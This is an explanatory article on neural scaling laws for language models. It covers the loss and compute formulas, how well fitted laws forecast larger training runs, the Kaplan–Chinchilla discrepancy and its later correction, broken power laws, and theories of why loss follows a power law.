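# Will scaling trends continue? How far smooth empirical laws can be extrapolated

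## What does it mean for a scaling trend to continue?

In machine learning, a scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's error from the model's size, the amount of data used to train it, or the amount of computation used to train it. The best-known scaling laws describe language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. As these models grew by many powers of ten, their error fell along smooth, surprisingly simple curves. Much forecasting about artificial intelligence (AI) assumes that these curves will continue beyond the largest models measured so far. But people use the word "scaling" for several trends, and some could easily continue while others stop, so it helps to know what a curve plots before asking whether it will continue.

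A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss measures how well this has worked on text outside the training set. It is the average, over all the tokens in that text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten, and one that gave every correct token a probability of one would have a loss of zero. Some papers call the loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

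Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) estimates compute at about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes part in roughly two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and four more when the training algorithm computes how to adjust the parameters. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. A run of 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP is one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) larger.

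A power law is a relation of the form y = a·x^k, in which multiplying x by a fixed factor always multiplies y by a fixed factor. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) uses the area of a square as its example. Doubling the side quadruples the area, whether the side is a millimeter or a mile long, so k is 2. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a + k·log x, so a power law is a straight line with slope k on a graph with logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal factors. Scaling graphs nearly always have such axes, and it is easy to forget that each tenfold step to the right requires ten times as large an increase in x as the step before. Because the line has the same slope everywhere, the formula alone can't be used to predict where it will stop holding.

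### The formula for loss

The version that most people now use comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models at the AI company DeepMind and fitted their losses with

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. Many words could follow "she ordered a", for example. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, since a finite model can only approximate the ideal predictor. The term B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Together, these two terms make up the reducible loss. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) has since refitted the same formula to a partial reconstruction of the data, while a recent survey, *Agentic Large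 Language Models* (2026), still prints the original constants.

Two models show how the terms trade off. Chinchilla, which Hoffmann's group trained to test their results, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Its size term is 0.083 and its data term is 0.163, for a total loss of about 1.94. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, used about the same compute but had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens. Its size term is smaller, at 0.052, but its data term is 0.251, for a total of about 1.99. Enlarging Gopher without giving it more text would have helped very little, because even infinitely many parameters would have left its loss at 1.94, roughly the same as Chinchilla's. Kaplan and colleagues had found the same effect two years earlier, with returns diminishing when either size or data is held fixed while the other grows.

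Training compute depends on both model size and the amount of data, so one can also plot loss against compute alone, using the best split between the two at each point. Kaplan's group found an exponent of about 0.05 for this curve. If the reducible loss follows a power law in compute with that exponent, ten times the compute multiplies it by 10^-0.05, or about 0.89, a fall of 11%. Each further tenfold increase cuts the remaining reducible loss by another 11%, so a hundredfold increase removes about 21% and a thousandfold increase about 29%.

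How steep a scaling curve looks depends on how much of the loss is counted as reducible. Kaplan's formula has no irreducible term E, so its exponent of 0.05 applies to the entire loss. In the Hoffmann fit, E is 1.69 and the exponents apply only to the loss above it. The best model size N in that fit grows roughly as compute to the power 0.45, so the size term shrinks as compute to the power −0.34 × 0.45, or about −0.15, and the data term shrinks at the same rate. Ten times the compute then removes about 30% of the reducible loss. For a model like Chinchilla, the reducible loss is only about 0.25, so the reduction is less than 4% of the total loss. Exponents from fits with and without E are therefore not directly comparable.

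### Where the idea came from

Forecasting large training runs from small ones predates today's language models. In *Learning Curves* (1993), Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories wanted to know whether a new network for reading handwritten digits was worth three weeks of training. They trained it on up to 12,000 images, fitted its error as a constant plus a power law in the number of images, and extrapolated to the full set of 60,000. The predicted error was less than half that of the older network, so the long run looked worthwhile, and the measured error agreed well with the prediction. The fit used three data points, and the extrapolation covered a factor of five in the number of images.

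Theorists of the time were deriving such curves for simple networks, and the phrase "scaling laws" was already in use. *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves* (Müller, Finke and colleagues) used a supercomputer to test the theorist Shun-ichi Amari's "universal asymptotic scaling laws", which predict that error falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of training examples. The error followed this prediction when t was large. At medium t it fell faster, so extrapolating a line fitted to that range would have underestimated the error at large t.

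*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang et al., 2017) applied the method to modern networks at Baidu. The researchers trained models for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition on increasing amounts of data, spanning two to three orders of magnitude, and used roughly 50 years of processor time. Error followed a power law in all four fields. The exponents lay between 0.07 and 0.35, well below the 0.5 or 1 that most theory had predicted, and better model designs lowered the curve without making it steeper. The researchers expected a full curve to start with a flat stretch, where the model has too little data to do better than guess, then follow the power law, and finally flatten again at the irreducible error. They had seen that last stretch only in toy problems.

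Kaplan's group, mostly at OpenAI, then focused on language models built on the transformer, still the dominant network design. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the power law in compute held over eight orders of magnitude. They saw no sign of a bend at the upper end, but noted that the curves must flatten before reaching zero loss. Hoffmann's group later recommended using additional compute to increase model size and data equally, rather than mostly to enlarge the model.

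GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, turned these curves into a theory of intelligence. The writer Gwern Branwen had expected the gains to tail off by about 100 billion parameters. Instead the loss fell as forecast, and GPT-3 could learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, an ability nobody had designed into it. Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* set out the strong form of the idea, which is that once researchers have a design that scales, ever larger networks will develop ever more sophisticated behavior because that is the easiest way to fit all the data.

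In Branwen's argument, a model learning to predict text starts with letter frequencies and spelling, which cut the loss quickly. It then learns associations between words, and then grammar. The errors that remain concern such things as whether ice cream in a freezer melts, or whether a character who died ten sentences ago can speak. Branwen argued that a model needs something that deserves the name of understanding to remove those errors. The essay also lists reasons for doubt, such as that the method might need more text than exists, or that models might go on improving only the surface of their predictions forever. Branwen could calculate that a thousand times GPT-3's compute should lower its loss from about 1.73 to 1.24, but wrote "I don't know" about what such a model would be able to do.

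### Three claims under one name

To get from a fitted curve to a forecast about future AI takes three separate claims:

1. Loss falls predictably with scale.
2. The scale of the largest models keeps growing each year.
3. Lower loss keeps bringing useful abilities.

Any one of these can fail while the other two hold.

A scaling law fails if loss drops by much less than the fitted curve predicted, even if developers keep training larger models and each drop is still useful. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin describe this flattening as the outcome that skeptics often expect. Hestness and colleagues saw a small version of it when their language models deviated from the power law on larger portions of the data. Larger batches of examples and larger parameter updates usually closed much of the gap. A curve can therefore flatten because of how the models were trained, and researchers need further experiments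 to distinguish this from a real limit.

The growth of the largest models is a different kind of regularity, a time trend, which tracks how a quantity changes from year to year. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Under a scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, that pace lowers the loss by about 8% a year, while 2.5-fold growth would lower it by a little over 4%. If investors stopped paying for larger runs, compute would stop growing, but the law would be just as accurate. Time trends do slow in this way. Epoch AI also reports that the computing capacity added each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That slowdown involved no change in how loss depends on compute.

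Loss can also fail to predict a model's abilities. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that average loss can follow a smooth curve while performance on particular tasks improves, levels off or gets worse. Because loss is averaged over many thousands of tokens, it can fall when a model gets better at predicting tokens that are irrelevant to the task.

Abilities can also improve much more than the loss suggests. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* gives the example of a task with 1,000 steps that must all go right. The task succeeds about 37% of the time if each step is 99.9% reliable, and about 90% of the time if each step is 99.99% reliable. An improvement too small to notice in the average can therefore turn a task from mostly failing to mostly working, provided that errors are independent, which in practice they may not be. Abilities can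 also grow without any improvement in pretraining loss. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, find that gains come increasingly from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model use more computation while it works out an answer. So a forecast about abilities could come true for reasons unrelated to the original scaling laws.

The claims about loss and about abilities also differ in how easily evidence could refute them. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the first the weak scaling hypothesis and argue that it is easy to test, since measured loss either fits the power law or doesn't. Their strong hypothesis holds that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls, and they argue that nothing could refute this as it stands, because it never commits to which abilities will appear or when. That seems right about any version that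 makes surprise part of the claim. A forecast that named a task, a score and an amount of compute would be perfectly testable. (The labels vary between authors: for Branwen, the "weak scaling hypothesis" was DeepMind's view that researchers must first invent the right algorithms piece by piece, and can then scale each piece.)

People who expect continuation believe that loss will keep following the curve for at least a few more orders of magnitude, that developers will find the money, chips and data to scale that far, and that better prediction will keep improving reasoning. Some, like Branwen, think this could lead to human-level intelligence. Interconnects is also optimistic that loss will keep falling as models scale up by another couple of orders of magnitude, but it treats talk of artificial general intelligence as fiction.

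Skeptics disagree about which claim is weak. Some expect the power law itself to flatten, or expect data, energy or money to run short before anyone can find out whether it does. Others accept that loss will keep falling but doubt that this matters much, because they think intelligence depends more on the design of the algorithm than on the amount of computation.

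## How well do fitted scaling laws predict larger models?

Researchers can test a scaling law by training models of many sizes, fitting a curve to all the results, and checking how closely it matches them. A harder test is to fit the curve to the small models only, predict the loss of a much larger model, and then train that model to check the prediction. The harder test is needed to judge whether a trend will continue, but much of the best-known evidence comes from the easier one.

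### Fits and forecasts that worked

Kaplan and colleagues found power laws that held over eight orders of magnitude in compute, six in model size, and a little over two in data. They left single-layer networks out of the fit because the curve has a visible lump where two-layer networks become better. Their joint formula for size and data fitted badly at the smallest dataset, which had about 20 million tokens. These exceptions matter little in practice, because nobody plans to build models that small, but they mean the power laws stop holding below some scale.

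The group checked some of its laws against others. From a formula for how loss falls during a training run, it calculated that loss should fall as compute grows, with an exponent of 0.054. This is close to the 0.050 it measured directly, but both numbers came from the same collection of models, so the comparison tests the laws' consistency rather than their ability to forecast. The group also warned that without a theory of the laws, "it's difficult to determine in what circumstances they can be trusted."

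According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, using no partial results from the run. Its engineers fitted a power law plus an irreducible loss, L(C) = aC^b + c, to models trained in the same way but with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. The loss was measured on OpenAI's own computer code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI reported that the fitted law predicted the final loss "with high accuracy."

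The GPT-4 forecast extrapolated a long way, over three to four orders of magnitude, and is probably the strongest single piece of evidence that scaling laws work at the scale of commercial models. It is also hard to check, because the report gives no figure for the error and does not disclose the amount of compute. Readers have to judge from a graph on which GPT-4's compute is set to 1. OpenAI had also designed its training methods to behave predictably at every scale, since tuning GPT-4 at full size would have been too expensive, so the forecast's success is partly evidence that this engineering worked.

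A more transparent test comes from particle physics. In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) trained transformers to sort jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions, into 210 classes. They fitted Hoffmann's formula to 136 models spanning three orders of magnitude in compute, up to 3 × 10^18 FLOP. Then they trained five more models, with up to 113 times the compute of the largest of these.

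| Parameters | Compute, relative to the largest fitted run | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 5× | 0.7807 | 0.7859 | −0.66% |
| 35 million | 10× | 0.7732 | 0.7706 | +0.34% |
| 67 million | 19× | 0.7678 | 0.7675 | +0.04% |
| 126 million | 37× | 0.7633 | 0.7634 | −0.02% |
| 397 million | 113× | 0.7567 | 0.7583 | −0.22% |

All five predictions were within 1%, and the average error was 0.26%. This is a real success, but a smaller one than it sounds, because the measured loss fell by only 3.5% between the smallest of the five models and the largest. Guessing the average of the five measured losses every time would have given an average error of about 0.9%. The fitted law did between three and four times better without using any of those losses.

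The law also predicted well even though the researchers could not determine its constants. Any irreducible loss between 0 and about 0.2 fitted the small models almost equally well, and the exponent for model size could lie between 0.14 and 0.29. This uncertainty hardly affected the forecast over two orders of magnitude, but it could matter a great deal over ten.

### The rule for dividing compute

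Kaplan's group also used its laws to recommend how to divide extra compute between model size and training data, but later work overturned the recommendation. The group found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the amount of training data as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should then make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the same exponents in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for model size, with 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54 for data. Under an equal split, model and data each grow about 3.2-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. The gap between the two rules widens as compute increases, and a thousandfold increase calls for a model 155 times larger under the old rule but 32 times larger under the new one.

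Hoffmann's group tested its conclusion by extrapolating. The largest runs in its second method, for example, used 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and DeepMind had used nearly 200 times that to train Gopher. All of the group's estimates implied that a model trained with Gopher's compute should have between 40 and 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion. The group built Chinchilla with 70 billion, and it predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a standard collection of test texts. Some of that advantage may be spurious, because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, which was more likely to include the test passages. But Chinchilla also scored better on other kinds of test, so this probably doesn't explain all of it.

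Chinchilla showed that the old rule recommended models that were too large at that scale. But two large runs are too few to determine an exponent, and the paper reports that the best model size was already falling below the fitted line at the highest compute budgets, so even the new rule might recommend models that are too large.

Careful measurements over many orders of magnitude gave the wrong exponent partly because loss is not very sensitive to model size near the optimum. By Kaplan's estimate, a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size needs only 20% more compute to reach the same loss. A small systematic error in the measured losses can therefore shift the apparent optimal size a lot. For the same reason, the curve of loss against compute can be nearly right while the advice about how to allocate the compute is wrong.

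Hoffmann and colleagues attributed most of the difference from Kaplan's results to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Partway through a long run it is still high, so the loss is higher than it would be in a run designed to stop there, and short training looks less effective than it is. Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, whereas most of their own had more than 500 million.

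Later work suggests that the small models mattered more than the schedule. Kaplan's group had left the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, out of their parameter counts. This table is a tiny share of a large model's parameters but can be more than half of a very small one's. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, assumed that Hoffmann's formula was correct and used it to simulate 20 models across Kaplan's range of sizes. When they counted parameters and compute in Kaplan's way and fitted a power law to the results, they got an exponent close to Kaplan's 0.73.

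So the two sets of measurements mostly agree, and Kaplan's group had fitted a straight line to a short piece of a curve. Pearce and Song show that the exponent for the best model size, counted without embeddings, tends to β/(α/3 + β) for very small models and is the usual β/(α + β) for large ones. With the constants from the refit in *Chinchilla Scaling*, those are about 0.76 and 0.51. Kaplan's group had left out the embeddings because doing so gave cleaner, straighter trends within the fitted range, but it also made the extrapolation worse.

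*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reached similar conclusions in experiments with about as much compute as Kaplan's, roughly a thousand times more than Pearce and Song used. It identifies another cause, the warmup, when the learning rate climbs to its full value at the start of training. Kaplan's standard warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens at the usual batch size. That is longer than the entire training run of a 10-million-parameter model, which at 20 tokens per parameter would be only 200 million tokens. Both this study and Pearce and Song's reproduced Hoffmann's exponent without lowering the learning rate during training, as long as it was tuned properly. Hoffmann's own explanation therefore doesn't seem to be the main one.

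The fit that replaced Kaplan's also had errors. *Chinchilla Scaling*, by four researchers at Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the original data points by reading colors and positions off a published graph, and found that the constants from Hoffmann's third method didn't fit them. The fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, as one of Hoffmann's lead authors has confirmed. The early stop also explains why Hoffmann's paper gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for one exponent, a precision that would have required about 600,000 training runs. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the data term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

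The corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. They support an even split between model size and data, and about 20 tokens per parameter, which is what Chinchilla used. (The faulty constants implied about 70.) The replication therefore strengthened the main result, but it changed the outlook for further scaling more. For a model like Chinchilla, the published constants give a loss of 1.94 and the corrected ones 1.97, a 2% difference. But the irreducible loss rises from 1.69 to 1.82, so the part that further scaling could remove shrinks by more than a third, from about 0.25 to 0.16, even though both fits use largely the same experiments.

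The even split doesn't hold for every kind of data either. For particle jets, Uslu and colleagues found that the best model size grows only as compute to the power 0.21, so nearly all extra compute should go into data. *Chinchilla Scaling* cites evidence that the best split for text depends on the text's quality.

### A line that held until it didn't

Extrapolations can also fail much more suddenly. In *On the Difficulty of Extrapolation with NN Scaling*, Luke Metz, who worked at Google Research, describes training a simple network with three hidden layers to classify photographs. He chose the learning rate using networks with 64 to 256 units in each layer, and kept it fixed as he increased the width. The losses of eight networks closely followed a straight line over a more than hundredfold range of widths. But a network slightly more than ten times as wide as the largest of these had a loss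 far above the line.

Metz was able to find out why. He trained networks of 12 widths with 12 learning rates and three random starting points each, or 432 runs in all, and found that wider networks need smaller learning rates. The old rate had been good enough for all eight original networks but was much too high for the new one. With a lower rate, the wide network would have come close to the original prediction. The best learning rate also appeared to follow a power law in width.

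The eight points showed no sign of this problem, and nobody could run 432 trials to diagnose it at the scale of a commercial model. Researchers have since developed recipes for avoiding it. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) reviews one, maximal update parametrization, which among other things divides the hidden layers' learning rate by the factor by which the network has widened. Models scaled up this way improve consistently with width, but the recipe doesn't guarantee the best settings, and the small model must not be too small. Metz's broader worry is harder to address. A training run has dozens of settings, most of them chosen at small scale, and any of them could cause trouble at the next order of magnitude.

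He suggests reading a scaling law as a forecast of the best achievable result, so if a large model falls short, something is probably badly tuned. Metz had heard that OpenAI often thinks this way, and it seems like a sensible attitude for an engineer. It's less useful for testing the law, because if every shortfall counts as bad tuning, no result could count against the law. Someone forecasting AI progress also has to account for bad tuning, because it affects what developers will actually achieve.

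### Why a close fit is weak evidence far away

Even with perfect tuning, data from a limited range can't tell certain curves apart. Consider two formulas for loss, where x is compute in units of the smallest run:

- 4x^−0.05, a pure power law that eventually falls to zero
- 1 + 3x^−0.0735, a steeper power law on top of an irreducible loss of 1

| x | 4x^−0.05 | 1 + 3x^−0.0735 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
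| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | none |
| 10^2 | 3.18 | 3.14 | 1.2% |
| 10^4 | 2.52 | 2.52 | under 0.1% |
| 10^6 | 2.00 | 2.09 | 4% |
| 10^8 | 1.59 | 1.77 | 11% |
| 10^12 | 1.00 | 1.39 | 39% |

Suppose researchers have trained models from x = 1 to x = 10^4. Over that range the two curves never differ by more than about 1.2%, and small changes to the constants would halve that difference. The remaining gap would be about 0.02, roughly the variation in loss that Kaplan's group estimated between runs that differ only in their random starting point. At x = 10^4 the irreducible loss makes up 40% of the total on the second curve, yet it is nearly undetectable from the data.

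Four orders of magnitude further on, the curves differ by 11%, and after another four they differ by 39%. They differ even more in the compute needed to reach a given loss. The first curve reaches a loss of 1.5 when x is about 3 × 10^8, and the second when x is about 4 × 10^10, which is more than a hundred times as much compute. Because loss falls so slowly with compute, a modest error in the predicted loss means a very large error in the predicted compute.

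This also limits what we can conclude from the successful forecasts. The two curves are still less than 2% apart at x = 10^5, one order of magnitude beyond the data, and 4% apart at 10^6, so a forecaster who had picked the wrong formula would do well at those distances. The GPT-4 and particle-physics results are therefore good evidence that scaling laws can predict the next two or three orders of magnitude, but much weaker evidence about the next eight. The fit by Uslu and colleagues has almost the same limitation. It agrees with their five larger models but can't distinguish an irreducible loss of zero from one of 0.2, and a forecast for far larger models would depend heavily on which value is right.

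The usual measures of fit don't help much. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a new one that combines its exponents with the way Kaplan's formula links size and data. On one collection of training runs, the Chinchilla formula had an R² of 0.995, meaning that it accounted for 99.5% of the variation in the fitted data. Yet its error on the most distant extrapolations was about three times its error inside the fitted region. The new formula roughly halved the error inside the region and did hardly any better than the old one at the greatest distance. (In a second version of the test it did much better there as well, so the pattern isn't universal.)

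Statisticians have long warned against inferring a power law from a straight line on logarithmic axes. The standard reference, *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (2009) by Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman, is about how often things of different sizes occur, such as cities with different populations. It shows that the common method of fitting a straight line to such data on logarithmic axes can give a badly wrong exponent, and doesn't indicate whether the data follow a power law at all. The paper recommends testing whether the data could plausibly have come from the fitted law, then comparing that law with alternatives that also look nearly straight, such as the lognormal distribution. Of 24 datasets that people believed to follow power laws, some passed these tests and others failed.

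The paper's advice to compare rival curves applies to neural scaling laws, but its specific methods don't carry over directly, because these laws describe how one measured quantity depends on another rather than how often each size occurs. Lavie and colleagues write that the exponents can change with how a neural network learns or how researchers prepare the data, and that the power-law form may itself be an artifact of fits that allow too few alternatives.

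### Curves that allow for a change of slope

One response is to fit a more flexible formula. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, borrowed one from astrophysics that joins several power laws smoothly together:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ)

Here y is the loss or another measure of performance, x is the quantity being scaled, and the product runs over n breaks, the points where the slope changes. The value that y approaches in the limit is a, b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ is the slope of the first segment. For each break, dᵢ is its position, cᵢ is the change in slope, and fᵢ sets how gradual the change is, with small values giving a sharp corner. With no breaks, the formula is an ordinary power law plus a constant.

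With a single break, when x is much smaller than d₁, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve has slope −c₀ on logarithmic axes (leaving out a). When x is much larger than d₁, the bracket is approximately (x/d₁)^(−c₁), so the slope becomes −(c₀ + c₁). A positive c₁ makes the curve steeper and a negative one makes it flatter. If c₁ is less than −c₀, the curve turns upward and y gets worse with scale. This happens in "double descent," where performance gets worse for a while as a model grows and then improves again, which no simple power law can describe.

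A broken power law with enough breaks can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit is not evidence for it. Caballero's group therefore tested how well it extrapolates. Using a public benchmark of scaling data, they fitted five formulas to the smaller scales and compared their errors at the larger ones. The broken power law was the most accurate on 69% of the image-classification tasks and 75% of the language tasks, while the next best formula was the most accurate on 14% and 10%. On several tests with one image collection, however, the broken power law's error was at least about 1.5 times that of a plain power law, presumably because it had too many adjustable parameters for the data available.

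Most of those tasks measure something other than pretraining loss, but five track the loss of language models as training data grows. On these five, allowing breaks made less difference. A pure power law, which assumes no irreducible loss, had errors of 0.6% to 1.7%. Adding a constant for irreducible loss cut the error to between 0.03% and 0.17%, and allowing breaks as well gave 0.04% to 0.10%. For pretraining loss, at least over the range in this benchmark, including this constant was far more important than allowing the slope to change. When Hu and colleagues later used the formula with breaks to predict task accuracy, its error was around four times higher on unfamiliar families of models than on familiar ones.

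The formula can describe a break that is already in the data, but predicting one beyond the data is harder. Caballero and colleagues trained networks to add four-digit numbers and found a sharp break at around 415 training examples, beyond which the error fell much faster. To extrapolate the curve correctly, they needed results from networks trained on at least 720 examples, well past the break. To test whether more careful measurement would have helped, they simulated the same curve without noise, as if they had averaged over infinitely many training runs, and still needed points up to 415 examples. They conclude that no existing method can extrapolate past a sufficiently sharp break that lies far enough beyond the largest model in the data.

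The formula shows why. Suppose that loss falls with an exponent of 0.05 until x reaches 10^9 and with an exponent of 0.03 after that, with f₁ = 0.2. At x = 10^12, the loss is 15% higher than it would be without the break. At x = 10^7, two orders of magnitude before the break, the break changes the loss by less than one part in a trillion, which no training run could measure. A gentler break, with f₁ = 1, would change it by about 0.02%, still far below the noise.

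Although the trend hasn't broken so far, the fit doesn't guarantee that it will continue. People who expect it to continue need another reason, such as a theory of why loss follows a power law or a record of how often similar trends have broken.

### What a fair test looks like

The most convincing test is a forecast that researchers register before the larger run produces results. They would need to commit in advance to the formula, the data used to fit it, and the rules for changing the learning rate and other settings with scale. Otherwise they could adjust any of these until the curve passed through the new point. If the model fell short of the forecast, they could still investigate the tuning, as Metz did, but the original forecast would count as a failure.

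The forecast should include a range and, ideally, the predictions of a rival curve that fits the small models equally well. In the example above, a measurement at x = 10^5 would need an error below 2% to favor either curve. A result that both curves predict reassures a developer who is about to spend a lot of money, but it doesn't help to choose between the curves.

Forecast errors are easier to judge when researchers report them as a share of the reducible loss, or as an equivalent amount of compute, rather than as a percentage of total loss. For a model like Chinchilla, a 1% error in total loss is about 8% of the reducible loss under the published constants. A developer would need roughly 70% more compute to lower the loss by that amount.

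OpenAI came fairly close to this standard with GPT-4. It forecast the loss without using any results from the run, and it registered predictions for a set of programming problems before training ended. It also said it hoped such registration would become a common goal in the field. But the public learned about the forecasts only after they had succeeded, and a company whose forecast failed would have little reason to announce it. Uslu and colleagues published every prediction next to its result, including the one that missed by 0.66%, and released the five models. Outsiders can't make the same comparison for the largest language models unless developers disclose the compute and loss of their runs, along with the forecasts that turned out to be wrong.

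## Why would a model's loss follow a power law?

A fitted curve can't show where it will stop being accurate, but a theory of what produces it might. If loss falls as a power law because of some property of text or of neural networks, the law should hold for as long as that property does. The 2024 review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* counted at least three distinct explanations for the power law and concluded that the causes "remain poorly understood." Researchers have since proposed more explanations without settling on one.

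Simple statistics predicts a power law when a model's size is fixed and its dataset grows very large. The random error in what the model learns then shrinks in proportion to 1/D, where D is the dataset's size, just as the variance of an average does. The loss therefore approaches its final value with an exponent of 1. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) reports this exponent across a variety of networks and datasets. But the exponents for language models are far below 1, so something else must be limiting their loss.

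### Data on a surface of limited dimension

A photograph of a face may contain a million pixels, but if only the angle and the lighting change between photographs, a few numbers can describe the differences. The photographs then lie on a curved surface of low dimension, called a manifold, inside the enormous space of possible images. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) assumes that a trained network maps its data onto a manifold of dimension d, and that it uses its parameters to divide this manifold into small regions and approximate the right answer within each.

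The exponent follows in three steps:

1. If each region has width s, covering the surface takes about s^−d regions. The number of regions grows with the number of parameters N, so s is proportional to N^(−1/d).
2. Within each region the network fits a linear approximation, whose error is proportional to s², like the gap between a curve and a short straight line drawn along it.
3. Near its minimum, the loss grows as the square of the error. It is therefore proportional to s^4, or N^(−4/d).

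The predicted exponent for model size is 4/d. Bahri and colleagues extended the argument to data. The distance from a new example to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so under the same assumptions the exponent for data is also 4/d.

The theory does well on artificial data. Sharma and Kaplan used a random "teacher" network with 2 to 19 inputs to label the data, then trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate it. They measured d separately, from the distances between neighboring points in the students' internal activations, and found that d almost equaled 4 divided by the measured exponent. When they replaced the squared error with the error to the power p, the exponent changed to about 2p/d, as predicted. In another test, the teacher added two unrelated functions, one of three inputs and one of six. The exponent then depended only on the six-input function, as the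 theory predicts if the student learns the two functions separately.

Real data fit the theory less neatly. One simple image classifier matched it well, but Bahri and colleagues describe the relationship on standard image datasets as "less clear." For language, Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 for model size implies a dimension of about 53, while Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. This is consistent with the theory, because 4/d is only a lower bound on the exponent when the data have extra structure that a network can exploit. But a bound this loose doesn't predict the exponent. Sharma and Kaplan also measured a dimension of only about 7 within a single passage of 1,024 tokens, so text may not have a single dimension. Kaplan's exponent also comes from a fit without an irreducible loss. Hoffmann's fit includes one, and its exponent of 0.34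 would imply a dimension of about 12, which is even further from 90.

The theory offers a neat explanation of why scaling laws hold over such long ranges. Halving the width of the regions takes 2^d times as many parameters, which for d = 53 is about 9 × 10^15. Making a model a million times larger would therefore narrow the regions by only 23%. The surface may well look much the same at two such similar resolutions, and if it does, the slope stays the same. With d = 12, though, the same increase would shrink the regions to less than a third of their width, so the argument is much weaker.

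Sharma and Kaplan give several reasons why the law could end. The model could run out of data, or the loss could reach the irreducible loss. The surface could also be like a pancake, which looks two-dimensional until one looks closely enough to see its thickness. A model large enough to resolve the thickness would have to fit a surface of higher dimension, and the scaling law would break to a shallower slope. If d rose from 12 to 15, for example, the exponent would fall from 0.33 to 0.27. One couldn't predict this break from the losses of smaller models, because by assumption they can't resolve the extra dimensions.

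### Patterns with power-law strengths

*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) starts from the statistics of the data instead of their geometry. From a table of how strongly each pair of measurements varies together, such as the brightness of two pixels, one can compute independent patterns of variation and rank them by strength. For small color photographs, and for Wikipedia text whose tokens had been converted to lists of numbers, Maloney and colleagues found that the strength of the i-th pattern falls roughly as i^−(1+α) over a few orders of magnitude, starting at about the tenth pattern.

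Suppose a model has learned the n strongest patterns. Its remaining loss is the combined strength of all the others, approximately n^−α/α. The number of features in the model or the number of training examples it has seen, whichever is smaller, limits n. Loss therefore falls as a power law with exponent α as the smaller number grows, and levels off if only the larger one grows. This power law comes from the one in the data, and random data without that structure don't produce it.

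Maloney and colleagues derived the full loss curve mathematically, and simulations matched it. But their model is a linear regression on random features, far simpler than a transformer, which learns its own features. Their analysis of photographs suggests that nonlinearity is one thing real networks contribute. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so the raw data contain at most 3,072 patterns. Passing the photographs through a nonlinear layer extended the power law beyond that limit, which a linear layer could not do.

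This theory and the previous one may describe the same thing in two ways. Bahri and colleagues show that for smooth functions on a surface of dimension d, the pattern strengths must fall at least as fast as a power law whose exponent depends on 1/d. If the strengths in typical data fall no faster than this minimum, the dimension determines the pattern strengths, which in turn determine the loss.

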